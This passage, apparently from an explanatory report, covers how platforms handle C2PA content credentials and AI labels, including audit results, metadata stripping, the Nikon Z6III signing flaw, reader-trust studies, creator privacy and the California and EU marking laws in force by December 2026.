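| LinkedIn | 67% | Recognised everything from Google and OpenAI, but missed Meta's tag |
| Pinterest | 67% | Recognised OpenAI's manifests and Meta's tag, but missed Google's manifests |
| YouTube | About 50% | Recognised everything from OpenAI, but missed Meta's tag |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed Meta's tag |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Recognised some of Meta's tags, but apparently ignored C2PA |

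LinkedIn and Pinterest both reached two thirds because each missed one of the three generators. Pinterest could read OpenAI's manifests but not Google's, which follow a different version of the specification and contain more complex statements. Meta has a seat on C2PA's steering committee, yet it didn't seem to be adding content credentials to pictures from meta.ai. Whether a file got a label could also depend on the device used to upload it.

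The results were still better than in Indicator's first audit in October 2025, when the five platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts. Every platform except Instagram had improved by March. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that platforms sometimes read credentials for internal purposes without displaying them.

Both audits tested an easy case, because the files came from large companies that had promised to mark AI content. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator that adds no marks.

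### Why files lose their manifests

Websites usually make copies of each picture in several sizes, and the software that does this often keeps the pixels and discards everything else, including the content credentials. Content delivery networks, which store copies of websites' files closer to readers, do this automatically. A manifest can also take up more space than an entire thumbnail. Platforms also have a privacy reason to remove photo metadata, because it can include the location of someone's home.

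Even if a platform keeps the manifest when it resizes a picture, the manifest no longer matches the picture unless the platform also signs one of its own.

Photos have been losing ordinary metadata in the same way for years. In September 2026, IPTC found no embedded information of any kind in 89.3% of the images it sampled. A 2018 study by the company IMATAG put the figure at 80%. The two studies sampled differently, but IPTC's choice of lead images should have lowered its figure.

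Some publishers have fixed the problem of images missing credit or copyright notices. The share of USA Today images with either notice rose from 0% in 2019 to 95% in 2026, while The Washington Post's share fell from 31% to zero. IPTC usually can't tell from outside whether a delivery network removed the information or the publisher never included it.

### What a missing label tells a reader

Suppose Ben scrolls past 1,000 pictures, 100 of them made by AI. If the platform labels 14% of AI pictures, as Instagram did in the audit, 14 get a label. The other 86 are among the 986 unlabelled pictures, so the chance that an unlabelled picture came from AI is 86/986, or 8.7%. Without any labels, the chance would be 10%.

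At LinkedIn's rate of 67%, the chance falls to 33/933, or 3.5%. This assumes that every AI picture came from one of the three companies in the audit and that nobody removed its marks. Pictures meant to deceive are the least likely to meet those conditions.

A missing camera credential is no reason to doubt a photograph, because almost every genuine press photograph reaches readers without one.

### When a valid credential misleads

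A signed manifest shows who made a statement about a file, but the statement can be false. If an editing program mislabels an AI picture as a photograph and signs the result, every cryptographic check still passes. Young and colleagues, in their study for Microsoft, therefore stress that readers should trust the content only as far as they trust the signer.

An accurate manifest can mislead people too. Suppose the kettle maker's rival generates a picture of a cracked lid, displays it on a good screen and photographs the screen. The camera correctly records in the manifest that its sensor captured the photograph, but readers may conclude that the cracked lid exists. Measuring depth can help expose a flat screen, but not every camera does this.

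### The Nikon camera that signed an AI picture

Nikon added content credentials to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Nikon (2025) presented its new Authenticity Service as a way to make images more credible. Eight days later, the company confirmed a flaw and suspended the service.

The photographer Adam Horshack had found the flaw in the camera's multiple exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture. At first, he used it to get a valid credential for a picture taken with a camera that had no credentials. Within weeks, he got his Z6III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how:

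1. He generated the picture with AI and encoded it in NEF, Nikon's own format for unprocessed photographs.
2. He inserted this data into an NEF file from a second Z6III, which didn't have the credentials feature.
3. He used the multiple exposure mode on the first camera, which signed the result as its own photograph.

The signed file was an exact digital copy of the AI picture, so Horshack didn't need to photograph a screen. He didn't need to steal the camera's private key either, because the camera itself signed the wrong picture.

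Suspending the service stopped new customers from getting certificates, but cameras that already had them could keep signing. A camera lost its certificate only when its owner connected it to Nikon's online service. In September, Nikon therefore revoked all the certificates it had issued. This also invalidated the credentials of genuine photographs, and Nikon told customers they could no longer use those credentials as proof of origin.

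Even after that, popular checking tools accepted the pug. They could look up whether a certificate had been revoked, but didn't by default. When Horshack turned the lookup on, the tools correctly rejected his pictures. heise online's *Photo news* reports that other checking sites also kept accepting the false pictures. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, a widely used checking program, to make the lookup automatic.

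PetaPixel concluded that Nikon couldn't fix the problem alone. Anyone who accepts a camera's signature also relies on the developers of the checking software, who may have no connection with the camera maker. Young and colleagues likewise recommend that checking sites update their lists of trusted signers after such incidents.

### Combining credentials with watermarks

A manifest is hard to forge but easy to remove. An invisible watermark is harder to remove, but it holds little information and has no signature of its own. Young and colleagues therefore recommend using both and reserving fingerprints for investigators.

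A "reversal" attack makes genuine content look synthetic or synthetic content look genuine. Suppose the kettle maker wants to discredit Ana's photograph of her kettle's cracked lid. It opens a copy in an AI editor, changes a few pixels of the kitchen wall and posts the result. The software correctly records that AI altered the picture. If the platform reduces this record to the label "AI", readers may decide that the crack is fake.

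Young and colleagues suggest that checking tools should show where a picture was edited, with a thumbnail of the original when they can. Ben would then see that only the wall had changed. They also recommend that the tools show the public only the most reliable results and reserve weaker evidence for investigators. This would prevent some mistakes, but most genuine pictures would have no result to display, so they also call for work to keep people from dismissing those pictures.

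If anyone can use a watermark detector without limit, an attacker can alter a picture slightly, test it, and repeat until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks in each file, before a company opens its detector to the public. In August 2026, Indicator looked for AI detectors from 13 companies, found six, and fooled all but one of them.

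### How labels affect readers' trust

Content credentials can make people doubt honest content as well as fakes. In 2023, Kevin Feng and colleagues published an online experiment in which 595 people in the United States and Britain judged social media posts with and without credentials describing the pictures' origins. The credentials often made participants more suspicious of deceptive pictures, as intended, but credentials that looked incomplete or invalid also led some participants to disbelieve honest pictures. Many confused the reliability of the credentials with the truth of the picture.

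If a platform kept a picture's manifest but recompressed the picture, the credential would fail its check, and readers might blame the photographer for damage the platform's software had done.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested labels on text in 2024, with nearly 5,000 participants. When a headline was labelled as AI-generated, people considered it less accurate and were less willing to share it, even if it was true or a human had written it. Labelling a headline "false" had an effect about three times as large. Both studies used online surveys, so they don't show how many people notice such labels in an ordinary feed.

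IPTC quotes Maurice Jakesch, who studies computational social science at Bauhaus University in Weimar, as warning that incomplete labels "may have unexpected consequences on online trust". For example, people who get used to seeing AI labels may start to assume that anything without one is real.

### Photographers who need to stay anonymous

Someone who films police violence may want people to believe the video without finding out who made it. Content credentials can record the time, place and device, as well as the creator's name. World Privacy Forum, a research group, reports that some users of content credentials want creators' identities to stay attached to their work wherever it goes, while other creators don't want anyone to identify them.

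C2PA's own analysis of possible harms includes abuse of the system by hostile governments, loss of control over personal information, and enforced suppression of speech.

C2PA answers that creators should be able to choose whether to include personal details, and that software can remove sensitive ones before publication. World Privacy Forum accepts that the specification provides for both but finds limits to each. Product makers can ignore the guidance on choice, and C2PA admits in its analysis that removed information may still be accessible in some cases. For example, an earlier copy of the file would still contain it.

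Removing the owner's name from the credentials may not keep them anonymous. If a camera has its own certificate, a single holiday picture posted under the owner's real name could identify them as the person who filmed the police, just as one signed post can unmask a pseudonymous reviewer.

People are also less free to leave out credentials if others distrust files without them. The World Privacy Forum notes that a missing credential can count against a file. An anonymous witness would then have to give up some privacy or some credibility, even though the measurements from news sites show that a missing credential proves nothing.

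### The law in December 2026

California and the European Union now require AI companies to mark their output, and California will soon extend its rules to platforms.

| Date | Where | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | California | Makers of generative AI put hidden information in AI-generated pictures, video and sound, and offer a free checking tool |
| 2 August 2026 | European Union | Makers of generative AI mark its output, including text, and organisations that use AI label deepfakes and some AI-generated text |
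| 2 December 2026 | European Union | AI systems that were on the market before August must also mark their output |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Large platforms display standard provenance data and stop knowingly removing it |
| 2028 | California | Cameras include provenance data by default |

The California legislature amended its rules in two acts that the governor signed on 30 September. SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, took effect immediately. It removed a threshold of a million monthly users, so smaller companies must now comply. The hidden information must include the names of the company and the AI system, the date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

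SB 1000 is meant to address two of the problems above. It lets companies reasonably limit their checking tools to prevent misuse, which could help against attackers who repeatedly test altered pictures. It also bars checking tools from revealing personal information in a file unless the person has agreed after being warned that the information can't be retracted from copies already in circulation.

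GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) gives the final text of the bill, which from 1 January will require large platforms to look for provenance data in the content they distribute, show whether AI generated or substantially altered that content, and let users inspect the details. Platforms will not be allowed to knowingly strip digital signatures or provenance data about the system used if it is technically feasible to keep them. They can ignore data that doesn't follow a widely adopted standard, and they don't have to display personal information. A California State Assembly analysis gives the date for cameras.

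In the EU, the rules come from Article 50 of the AI Act. A July regulation postponed some of the act's deadlines, but COBALT (2026), a law firm, notes that Article 50 still applied from 2 August. Only older systems got extra time for marking. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. It describes commitments for companies that make generative AI and organisations that use it. Faegre Drinker explains that makers generally have to mark their output in several layers, so that one mark may survive if another disappears. By 18 November, the code had 266 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026).

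### Do these laws protect a user's words?

None of these laws forbids a platform from altering a user's text. They are mainly about telling people when AI was involved. If an employee of the shop changed Ana's "fast" to "slowly" by hand, neither California's rules nor Article 50 would require the shop to tell anyone.

California's rules for AI companies don't cover text, as TechInformed points out. Even for video, a company doesn't have to add hidden information after a "minor modification", and the rules count sharpening as one. YouTube's unannounced processing of Shorts in 2025 might therefore have been exempt, even if it had used generative AI.

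California's rules for platforms use the broader word "content", which could include text. But they apply only to social media, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They don't cover ordinary online shops, even those that host many reviews.

The ban on stripping might still help some authors indirectly. Suppose Ana posts text with a C2PA manifest on a large social network. If the network rewrites a sentence, the manifest no longer matches the text, and removing the manifest to hide the mismatch could break the law. Nobody has tested this reading in court. The ban might not cover a signature in a format Ana designed herself. Only public officials can sue for the penalties.

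The EU rules come closer to requiring disclosure when a platform rewrites posts with generative AI. The AI's maker has to mark its output in a form that software can detect, although Article 50 exempts AI that only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what it receives. The platform has to tell readers only if the text informs the public on a matter of public interest, and few product reviews do. Even then, it doesn't have to label text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that media companies can use their existing editorial procedures to meet this exception.

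Ana would have a better chance under the US rule on consumer reviews, or under defamation law if a platform put damaging words under her name. But many platforms' terms of service license them to modify users' posts, and in any dispute she would first have to show what she originally wrote.
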